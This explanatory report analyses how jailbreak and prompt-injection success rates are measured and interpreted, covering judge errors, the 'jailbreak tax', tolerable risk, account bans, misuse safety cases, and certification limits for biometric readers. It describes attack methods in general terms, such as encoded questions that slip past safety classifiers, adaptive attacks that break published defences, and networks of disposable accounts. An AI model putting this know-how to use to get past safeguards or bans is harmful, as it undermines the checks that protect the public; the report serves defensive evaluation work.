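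The requests were part of the problem. The original study had reported success rates of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, even with one answer per request and no jailbreak. Some of the supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Requests like these raise the success rate against every model and reveal little about any of them. Kaur similarly argues that an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe.

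Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on exactly half of the requests to each model, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes for the first model and mostly failures counted as successes for the second. In practice, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for harmful help, an error they rarely made with other models.

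Judge errors can also distort comparisons between subjects. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of successes in biology but 11% in cyber. If attacks truly succeeded half the time in both, the observed rates would be about 33% and 44%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each type of attack. They also found that evaluators usually can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records of individual attempts.

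Evaluators also combine scores in different ways. Angell and colleagues scored ten answers to each prompt, then measured a jailbreak's strength by the average score and its success by the highest. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and zero nine times gets 0.09 for strength and 0.9 for success. Similar success rates can also hide different weaknesses, as *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so two attacks that look equally effective may call for different defences.

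The choice of attack can matter more than the definition of success or the judge's errors. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported rates near zero. Correcting for judge errors would not have revealed the problem, because the original counts could have been accurate for the attacks the developers tried. A near-zero rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the testers adapted their attacks to the defence.

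### Whether the answer is any use

A jailbroken answer can be detailed, relevant and wrong. FAR.AI's judge doesn't check accuracy, and few evaluators could check it safely for instructions on making a weapon. For an attacker who needs correct answers, the relevant cost is:

cost per correct answer = cost per success ÷ share of successful answers that are correct

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured accuracy by using harmless questions with known answers. They took multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and mathematics problems, and made models refuse to answer them, either by instruction or by further training. For some tests, they instead reworded the mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, so that a model's existing safeguards would block them. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original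 model:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

Refusals don't count towards jailbroken accuracy, so the tax measures only how good the answers are once the jailbreak has worked.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the worst jailbreak removed 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. A correct answer would then cost about 11 times as much as with a jailbreak that got answers just as often and had no tax. On the reworded problems, two jailbreaks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but some jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

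Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between a jailbreak's success rate and its jailbreak tax, so success rates alone aren't enough to identify the most useful attack. The tax was also about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion.

A later study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion about model size and capability. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, in Anthropic's bounty programme or as expert red-teamers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

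On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks encoded the question, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode it.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The jailbreaks with the highest tax in the 2025 study used a second language model to rewrite the prompt, which may have lost some of the question's meaning despite instructions not to change it. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, so a model that could decode the text received the whole question. They also included refused questions when calculating accuracy, while Nikolić and colleagues excluded them. The newer study is the better guide to current models because it tested more capable ones, although all five came from Anthropic. The researchers also work there, but bias in Anthropic's favour is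 unlikely to explain the result, since it removes a reason to think the company's models are safe.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate the loss. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that falls from 80% to 74% has lost 7.5% of its score but 11% of its margin above chance.

An accurate answer also doesn't help an attacker if the safeguards block it. Zhu and colleagues tested the 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts on three models, and most did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some elaborate jailbreaks got 52% to 92% of prompts past the classifier, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. One automated attack got 92% to 100% of prompts past it, and the model lost less than 5%. Making this attack better at evading the classifier did not make the answers worse. However, these pass rates count every exchange the classifier let through,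 whether or not the answer was harmful.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making it less capable. That seems right for single questions, especially those that test recall. Across the models, the average performance loss was 12.0% on the questions that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on those that needed the most. But in a preliminary test on a longer biology task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

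Errors that accumulate across steps could explain the larger loss. If a jailbreak made each step of a six-step task 7.7% less likely to be right, and every step had to be right, the chance of completing the task would fall by about 38%. An attacker following a long procedure might therefore get much less help than the single-question results suggest, unless they could recognise a wrong step and ask again.

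## How many successful attacks a deployment can tolerate

The number of successful attacks a developer can tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. If each successful attack on an AI agent costs its owner $150, a company can budget for a few hundred a year. If a jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, the developer might not be able to tolerate even one.

### When losses add up

If each success does limited damage, the average success rate is informative, because the loss is proportional to it:

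expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a company runs agents that read customers' email. Attackers send them 200,000 prompt injections a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the company $150. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. If attacks succeed independently, the actual loss will fall between about $287,000 and $313,000 in 19 years out of 20. If the company can afford to lose only $60,000 a year, it can tolerate at most 400 successes a year, so the success rate has to be 0.2% or less.

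The calculation treats the number of attempts as fixed, but attackers respond to the success rate. An attacker who pays 50 cents per attempt and gains $100 per success breaks even at a success rate of 0.5%. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.4% would make these attacks unprofitable, so the loss might fall by much more than 60%.

The loss per success is also an average. If one successful injection in 1,000 empties a bank account holding $50,000, it adds $50 to the average loss per success, and a test that counts only successes will not show this increase.

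In November 2025 Anthropic wrote, about its browser agent Claude for Chrome, that a 1% success rate for prompt injection "still represents meaningful risk". Anthropic tested the agent with an automated attacker that combined injection techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 and new safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. If a user's agent faced 50 attacks of this quality in a year, and they succeeded independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 51%.

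Anthropic nevertheless released the agent to all Max plan subscribers at the same time, so it presumably considered the risk tolerable for them. It did not say what rate would be low enough. No single rate could be right for every user, because someone whose agent only reads the news has much less to lose than someone whose agent can send money.

### When the first success matters

Now suppose that 500 people a year each make one serious attempt to get a model's help with a weapon, and that any success would be a catastrophe. What matters is the chance of at least one success:

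| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.002% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

Halving the success rate from 1% would halve the company's losses in the email example, but here a catastrophe would remain almost as likely as before. To keep the annual chance of a catastrophe down to 1%, the developer needs a success rate of about one in 50,000. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 150,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate is this low.

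The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because most people who get past a safeguard would still fail at the rest of the task. If q is the chance that a successful jailbreak leads to the catastrophe, then for small risks:

tolerable number of successes ≈ largest acceptable chance of catastrophe ÷ q

If the developer accepts a 1% chance a year and q is one in 1,000, it can tolerate about 10 successful jailbreaks a year, or 2% of the 500 attempts. If q is one in ten, it can tolerate only 0.1 a year, or 0.02% of attempts. The tolerable success rate differs by a factor of 100 between these two values of q, and red-teaming can't measure q.

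The first success also matters when other people can copy it, even if each use does little damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone publishes a reusable attack on the email agents, and that attackers use it successfully 20,000 times before the company blocks it, causing $150 of damage each time. The expected loss is again $300,000 a year, but the company loses nothing in most years and $3 million in a year when an attack is published, so the average is a poor guide to the loss in any single year. The company would learn more by measuring how much it costs to discover such an attack and how long it takes to block one, since blocking it in half the time would roughly halve the damage.

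### Attackers who can afford to fail

The attacker's tolerance for failure matters too. Irregular, the company that proposed reporting expected cost per success for cyberattacks, thinks the measure suits groups with limited resources that attack many systems and don't mind if most attempts fail. Money is the main barrier for these groups because they can usually try the same target again, they face few consequences if caught, and defenders struggle to distinguish their attempts from ordinary traffic.

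Irregular contrasts them with a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants to get into one system. A failed attempt might alert the defenders, cause a diplomatic incident or close the route permanently. The group may have plenty of money but only a few chances, so Irregular thinks a high probability of success within a small number of attempts could matter more than cost. An evaluator worried about this kind of attacker should report the probability of success within one, two or five attempts.

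Many attackers fall between these extremes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure closes the route with probability b. An attempt then ends the attack in success with probability p, ends it in failure with probability (1 − p) × b, or leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance that the attack eventually ends in success is:

chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × b]

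If b, the chance that a failed attempt closes the route, is 0, a patient attacker always succeeds eventually, so only the cost matters. If b is 1, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is p, the success rate on a single attempt. If p is 1% and b is 50%, that chance is about 2%, and spending more doesn't raise it.

### What a ban costs

When a developer bans accounts, each failed attempt may close one route, but the attacker can open another by getting a new account. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 1% and a failed one leads to a ban with probability 20%. The chance that an account succeeds before the developer bans it is:

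0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

Someone who can only ever open one account has a 4.8% chance of success. Someone who can keep buying accounts will need about 21 of them on average. The average number of attempts per success is still 100, but they are spread over 21 accounts at about five attempts each. If an attempt costs c and an account costs A:

expected cost per success = c ÷ p + A × [p + (1 − p) × b] ÷ p

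There is no good public price for an account with an AI developer, but researchers have tracked the price of one component, phone verification. Many online services text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price over the year to July 2025 as $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. A working account costs at least this much. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

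The table assumes a 1% success rate and five cents per attempt. The $100 account is hypothetical and represents a service that checks identity documents.

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Accounts per success | Cost per success, $0.26 accounts | Cost per success, $4.93 accounts | Cost per success, $100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $5 | $10 | $105 |
| 1% | 2 | $6 | $15 | $204 |
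| 5% | 6 | $7 | $34 | $600 |
| 20% | 21 | $10 | $108 | $2,085 |
| 50% | 51 | $18 | $254 | $5,055 |
| 100% | 100 | $31 | $498 | $10,005 |

Banning an account after every failed attempt makes a success only about six times as expensive as with no bans if accounts cost 26 cents, but 95 times as expensive if they cost $100. When accounts make up most of the cost and b is much larger than p, the cost per success is close to A × b ÷ p. Doubling the account price A, doubling the ban rate b, or halving the success rate p then roughly doubles the cost per success.

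Banning more readily also hurts innocent users. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 harmless requests a month, the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them, and a fifth of those flags lead to a ban. The developer would ban about 9.5% of such customers every month. If the developer instead counts each flag that would have led to a ban as a strike, and bans an account at its third strike in a month, the share falls to about 0.015%.

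The three-strike rule helps attackers much less than it helps customers. Under the rule, an attacker has about a 14% chance of succeeding before an account is banned, and so needs about 7 accounts per success instead of 21. Wrongful bans fall about 600-fold. The benefit is smaller for customers whose work resembles an attack. A biologist whose requests collect strikes 20 times as often as a typical customer's would still have about a 32% chance of being banned each month.

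Large networks of disposable accounts already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. The companies wanted training data rather than forbidden answers, so their accounts may have lasted longer than a jailbreaker's would. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Google Cloud describes attackers who register accounts automatically and exploit free trials, which can make an attempt almost free.

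*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that defences which track a user's behaviour over time work only if the developer can link that behaviour to a stable identity. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. In the table, this moves the attacker to a column further right. The checks also deter some honest customers, and neither the success rate nor the false-positive rate includes this effect.

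### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who finds one model too expensive to break can try another developer's. Timm and colleagues rate a safeguard as strong if finding a reusable jailbreak costs more than $5,000 and weak if it costs less than $500. In July 2026, customers could choose between models at both ends of this scale.

Suppose an attacker expects a crime to pay $50,000 if it works. The crime has a 10% chance of working with help from a very capable model and a 4% chance with help from a weaker one. Jailbreaking the weaker model costs $300, which leaves an expected profit of $1,700. The capable model offers a better expected profit only while its jailbreak costs less than $3,300. If its developer raises the cost to $5,000, the attacker switches to the weaker model, and the crime's chance of working falls from 10% to 4%. Raising the cost further doesn't lower that chance.

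A developer that ignores the possibility of attackers switching to another model would therefore overstate the benefit of its safeguards. But the safeguards still matter, because they push the attacker towards a less useful model. They matter most for harms that only the most capable models can assist with, since the attacker may have no other model to switch to.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the attackers OpenAI bans increasingly appear to use several models. For example, some Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that OpenAI had previously disrupted an actor that Anthropic also flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.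 These cases show that using several providers is practical, but not how often attackers switch because a model refused. An attacker might combine models simply because each is better at something.

Attackers can also use a downloadable model whose safeguards someone has removed, and then no provider can ban them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected about 16,000 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned such models. Of these, 62.5% advertised ready-made services, including some that claimed to run on GPT-J-6B, a small model from 2021. The rest included instructions for building a similar service at home. An attacker who switches to such an old model avoids the safeguards but loses most of the capability of a newer one.

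### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could combine these considerations into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The paper's example covers misuse of a hypothetical AI assistant by "novices", people with little relevant expertise and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that releasing the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm each year.

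The developer first measures how long the safeguards delay people. Experts write a representative set of the harmful requests a novice would need to make, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. Each answer is scored from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots a curve of requests answered against hours spent.

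Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately, because constant bans would leave red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer instead adds time to that person's total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. In the earlier example, an attacker goes through about 20 bans per success. If replacing an account took three hours, bans would add about 60 hours to each success.

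The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves to estimate E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. If an unguarded user would make Q useful requests a day, r requests take r ÷ Q days without safeguards and r ÷ Q + E(r) days with them. The model assumes that a guarded user who spends the longer time has the same chance of causing harm as an unguarded user who spends the shorter time:

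guarded chance at time [r ÷ Q + E(r)] = unguarded chance at time [r ÷ Q]

For example, if a novice makes 10 requests a day, 300 requests take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to make 30 days of progress.

Safeguards reduce harm in this model because people give up. Experts estimate how long each would-be attacker is willing to spend, and the developer averages the chance of success over those times:

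expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The added risk, or "uplift", is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the second quantity uses the success curve for an unguarded assistant, which looks like a misprint.)

The following numbers are invented. They assume that safeguards triple the time needed to make any given amount of progress.

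| Time the person will spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 1.72% | 0.36% |

At 20 attempts a year, an unguarded assistant would add about 0.32 successful attacks a year, or roughly one every three years. The guarded assistant would add 0.046, or one every 22 years. If each successful attack did $1 billion of damage, the guarded assistant would add $46 million of expected harm a year. A developer that set its limit on expected harm at $100 million a year could release the guarded assistant, even though some novices would get past the safeguards.

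The red-team curves are the only input that the developer measures by attacking the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage per success, how long people will persist and how likely they are to succeed without AI. Tests of the unguarded model's abilities help estimate the remaining inputs. The number of attempts and the damage are probably the least certain, because few attacks of this kind have happened. The risk estimate is proportional to both, so a range of 5 to 80 attempts a year gives an added risk of about 0.01 to 0.18 attacks a year.

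Persistence is almost as hard to estimate, because red-teaming can't show how long a determined attacker would keep going. In the example, the 10% of attempts that last a year account for 87% of the added risk. If 20% lasted a year and fewer stopped after a month, the added risk would nearly double.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they acknowledge that some of its six assumptions are false. For instance, it treats the number of attempts as fixed, although publicity about a jailbreak might encourage more people to try. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order however long the safeguards delay them. If the delay were long enough, the formula would give novices a lower chance of success than they would have without the assistant. A real attacker would stop using the assistant before then, so the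 developer should never let its estimate of their chance with the safeguarded assistant fall below their chance without AI.

Clymer and colleagues argue that developers can make all six assumptions conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. But they warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

The choice of baseline matters because attackers can switch providers. Suppose three developers release equally good assistants with equally strong safeguards. If each developer includes the other two assistants in its baseline, each can say that its assistant adds almost nothing, even though together the three raise the number of attacks from 0.026 to 0.072 a year. A regulator that wants to limit the total would need a baseline that excludes all three.

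The safety case also covers a sudden failure of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a universal jailbreak that makes the guarded assistant behave like an unguarded one. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to cross the limit, because a novice still needs time to carry out an attack. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. For early warning, the developer keeps red-teamers working after release and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

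Clymer and colleagues recognise that this argument fails for harms that take only a few days or a few requests. In those cases the developer can't rely on a fast response and has to make the first successful attack unlikely.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it that month after a single reported bypass. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to selected partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

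The suspension did follow a safeguard failure, though a minor one by Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

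Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new releases. The evidence on other models supports this, since testers have found a way past nearly every safeguard they have attacked at length. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and other jailbreaks narrow, and to catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak.

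The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it is unclear whether officials meant to tolerate no bypasses. They may have feared that the same technique would also produce more harmful answers. Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that the reported answers added little to what attackers could already get, but it can't rule out a more harmful use of the technique.

Counting bypasses would also have been unfair to Fable 5, because Anthropic had set the model's cyber classifiers, like its biology classifiers, to block a wide margin of requests around the harmful ones. A jailbreak that only gets requests in this margin answered counts as a success in a test but does little damage. If regulators counted all bypasses equally, a developer could improve its record by blocking fewer borderline requests, which would make the model less safe.

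Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to propose a way to rate jailbreaks by severity. Two of the four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many different harmful tasks it works on. The other two resemble the Frontier Model Forum's scores for ease of deployment and discovery. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on at least the first criterion. Anthropic still blocked it with a new classifier, which also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

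## Minimum robustness rules for biometric readers and certified security products

Organisations that certify fingerprint and face readers already publish numerical limits on how many attacks may succeed. A biometric reader is a classifier that scores how closely a finger or face matches the owner's stored record and accepts the person if the score passes a threshold.

The traditional measure of a biometric reader's security is the false accept rate, the share of strangers it lets in. Testers measure it with strangers who present their own finger or face and don't try to resemble the owner. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry body that certifies login technology, warns that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. According to SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security*, Android's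 developers added a separate measure of how often a reader accepts fakes in Android 8.1 because the older measures didn't account for an active attacker.

### Counting accepted fakes

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, a gelatin cast of a fingerprint or a mask. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the international standard for testing resistance to these attacks. For a complete reader, testers calculate the impostor attack presentation accept rate:

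accept rate = (attacks accepted ÷ attacks made) × 100%

The standard defines this rate for one "species" of fake at a time, meaning fakes made by the same method from different people's fingers or faces. Gelatin casts made with two different recipes are two species. A rate pooled over several species therefore does not meet this definition.

To certify a biometric reader, the FIDO Alliance requires an accredited laboratory to test it against 14 types of fake. Six are Level A fakes, such as a photograph from social media, which take a layman less than a day with ordinary equipment. Eight are Level B fakes, such as a paper mask, which take up to a week and some skill. The laboratory recruits 15 volunteers, makes one fake of each type for each volunteer, and attacks the reader ten times with each fake. That comes to 210 fakes and 2,100 attacks, or 150 attacks per type.

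Each of these attacks can include several attempts and ends when the reader accepts or rejects. The manufacturer chooses the maximum number of attempts, k, although the whole process should take no more than 30 seconds. The accept rate is therefore the rate of success within k attempts.

### Current limits

These rules also limit the false reject rate, the share of genuine users turned away. The table lists the FIDO Alliance's limits and those Android had published for its two lower classes by July 2024.

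| Rule | Accept rate for any one type of fake | Accept rate for all fakes pooled | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | no limit | 7% and 5% |
| FIDO, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | no limit | 7% and 5% |
| FIDO, face checks against an identity document | 7% | 4% | 7% or 5% |
| Android Class 2 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Android Class 1 | 40% | 30% | 10% |

Android also limits the average share of fakes accepted at each level of attack. A Class 2 reader can accept up to 20% of Level A fakes and 30% of Level B fakes. A reader in Class 3, the top class, can accept up to 7% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*. The article also reports critics' view that a reader described as strong should accept closer to 1%.

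The US standards agency NIST has been less demanding. The second public draft of its SP 800-63B-4, as quoted in a comment by FaceTec, recommended that readers detect fakes and that tests show an accept rate below 15%. It required only that testing follow the ISO standard. FaceTec, which sells face-verification software, asked for a limit of zero.

NIST's earlier guidance recommended a limit of 10% on accepted fakes. A commenter whose public comment was published by NIST (2020) called this far too high and thought 0.1% over at least 1,000 tests would be reasonable, combined with a false reject rate of 5%. But even if all 1,000 attacks failed, the test would show only that the attack success rate was below about 0.3%. The draft loosened the limit on fakes, but the revision tightened the limit on accepting strangers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, as Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication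 accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported at an earlier stage of drafting.

### How strict the limits are

For false rejections, the FIDO Alliance requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit, so a small test makes it harder for the manufacturer to pass. For fakes, the laboratory counts successes without calculating a confidence interval. A reader passes the 7% limit if it accepts at most 10 of 150 attacks of each type, and the 15% limit if it accepts at most 22.

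If attacks are independent, a reader whose true rate of accepting one type of fake is exactly 7% would pass on that type about half the time. A reader has to pass on all 14 types, so one with a true rate of 5% for every type would pass the whole test only about 14% of the time, while one with a true rate of 3% would pass about 92% of the time. A manufacturer that wants to be confident of passing therefore has to do much better than 7%, as the FIDO Alliance expects.

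However, attacks with the same fake probably aren't independent. If one volunteer's mask fools the reader every time and the other 14 masks never do, the reader accepts 10 of 150 attacks and passes, even though an attacker who targets that volunteer always gets in. More attacks with the same 15 masks would not reduce this uncertainty much, because the test needs more people.

The accept rate also doesn't measure the chance that an attacker eventually gets in. The FIDO Alliance caps face checks against identity documents at five transactions, but laboratories are advised to turn this cap off during testing. An attacker with five independent tries would get past a reader that accepts 10 of 150 fakes about 29% of the time, and past one that accepts 22 of 150 about 55% of the time.

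Under Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, a phone with a Class 1 biometric requires a PIN, pattern or password after three incorrect attempts or four idle hours. If the phone accepts a particular fake 40% of the time, as Class 1 permits, an attacker with three independent tries has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The three-attempt limit still helps, because without it the attacker could keep trying until the fake worked.

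The FIDO Alliance also applies the formula for repeated attempts to people who enrol several fingers, because each finger gives a stranger another chance to match. The combined false accept rate can't exceed 1 in 10,000, so a reader that accepts 1 in 50,000 strangers per finger can enrol up to five fingers.

### Passing on average and failing on masks

Suppose a laboratory tests a face reader that checks people against their identity documents. The reader accepts 2 of 150 attacks for each of 13 types of fake, but 40 of 150 for paper masks. In total it accepts 66 of 2,100 attacks, or 3.1%, which is within the pooled limit of 4%. But it accepts 27% of the mask attacks, nearly four times the 7% limit for any one type, so it fails certification.

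The pooled rate would be right for an attacker who picked one of the 14 types at random on each try. With five tries, that attacker would succeed about 15% of the time. An attacker who knew about the weakness would use a mask on all five tries and succeed about 79% of the time.

The pooled rate also depends on which other fakes the laboratory includes. If it had tested only seven types, with the same results for each, the reader would have accepted 52 of 1,050 attacks, or 5.0%, and would have failed on the pooled rate too. Adding seven types that rarely work lowered that rate without making masks any less effective.

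A pooled limit is still useful alongside a limit for each type, because it catches readers that are too weak overall but have no single weak point. A reader that accepted 9 of 150 attacks (6%) of every type would pass each individual limit, but it would fail the FIDO Alliance's pooled limit because it accepted 126 of 2,100 attacks in total.

The reader with the mask problem would meet all of Android's Class 2 limits on fakes, since its 27% rate is below 40%. Android strongly recommends, but doesn't require, a rate below 20% for every type of fake in that class.

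### Scoring the attacker's effort

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smartcards and operating systems, sets a minimum level of attacker effort instead of a maximum success rate. The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme is based on Common Criteria (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026).

Evaluators look for ways to break a product and score what each successful attack requires. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors, and the total is the "attack potential" that an attacker needs.

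Suppose an expert extracts the keys from an office door controller. The work takes three weeks, including practice on four bought controllers, and requires public documents and power-analysis tools. The attack requires one evening with the target. The last column shows the score if the expert then publishes a program that lets anyone with the same tools repeat the attack in an hour.

| Factor | Range of points | Expert's attack | Attack with the published program |
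|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (multiple bespoke) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 15 | 5 |

The methodology converts the total into a rating: Basic for 0 to 9 points, Enhanced-Basic for 10 to 13, Moderate for 14 to 19, High for 20 to 24, and Beyond High for 25 or more. The expert's attack is rated Moderate, so the controller could still be certified at the third of five levels of vulnerability testing, which requires resistance only to Enhanced-Basic attackers. It would fail the fourth and fifth levels. After the program's release, the controller would fail all five.

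The points imply equivalences between different kinds of effort. A layman who needs two months scores 7, the same as a proficient person who needs one month. The methodology says its values "are not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may have to adjust them for different technologies.

Smartcard evaluators use an adjusted version. The general table gives one score for finding and using an attack together, while the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the two stages separately, because someone may publish a script after finding the attack. Slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry group that develops standards for secure chips, compare the scales. On the smartcard scale, an attack earns 6 points if it takes more than four months to find, and 10 more if it takes that long each time it is used. The scale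 therefore gives more weight to the time needed to reuse an attack than to the time needed to find it. It still adds the scores for the two stages, so great difficulty in finding an attack can make up for easy reuse.

### How the score treats luck

An attack's score doesn't include its chance of success. The methodology's basic model leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely chance events, though an evaluator may use them to justify a different rating.

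Its own worked example uses the average attack time. An attacker guesses a user's pass number at a terminal that allows 60 guesses an hour. In the worst case, there are 5,026 possible numbers, so an attack takes about 42 hours on average and scores one point. An attacker who gave up after 24 hours would score zero, but would still have a 29% chance of success.

One point doesn't matter there, but the difference can be large for slower attacks. Suppose a search is certain to succeed within 12 months and equally likely to do so at any time in that period. The average search takes six months, which earns 17 points for time, enough for a Moderate rating without points for any other factor. An attacker who stops after one month has about an 8% chance of success, and the search earns only 4 points for time, which is Basic. A product could therefore be certified at the third level, as resistant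 to Enhanced-Basic attackers, or fail at every level, depending on whether the evaluator scores the average search or the short one.

### What a certificate tells a buyer

A limit on the attack success rate gives a buyer a probability only for the attacks that were tested. A company that buys a BioLevel 2 reader knows that, for each of 14 types of fake, at most 10 of the laboratory's 150 attacks succeeded. The test leaves out the silicone masks and 3D-printed faces that the FIDO Alliance classes as Level C, so a reader that accepts a silicone mask every time could still be certified.

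A Common Criteria level instead gives a buyer a minimum effort for a successful attack. If a product passes at the third level, evaluators found no successful attack that scored below 14 points. The product may still have known weaknesses that only stronger attackers can exploit, and the level doesn't measure how often a weaker attacker might succeed by chance.

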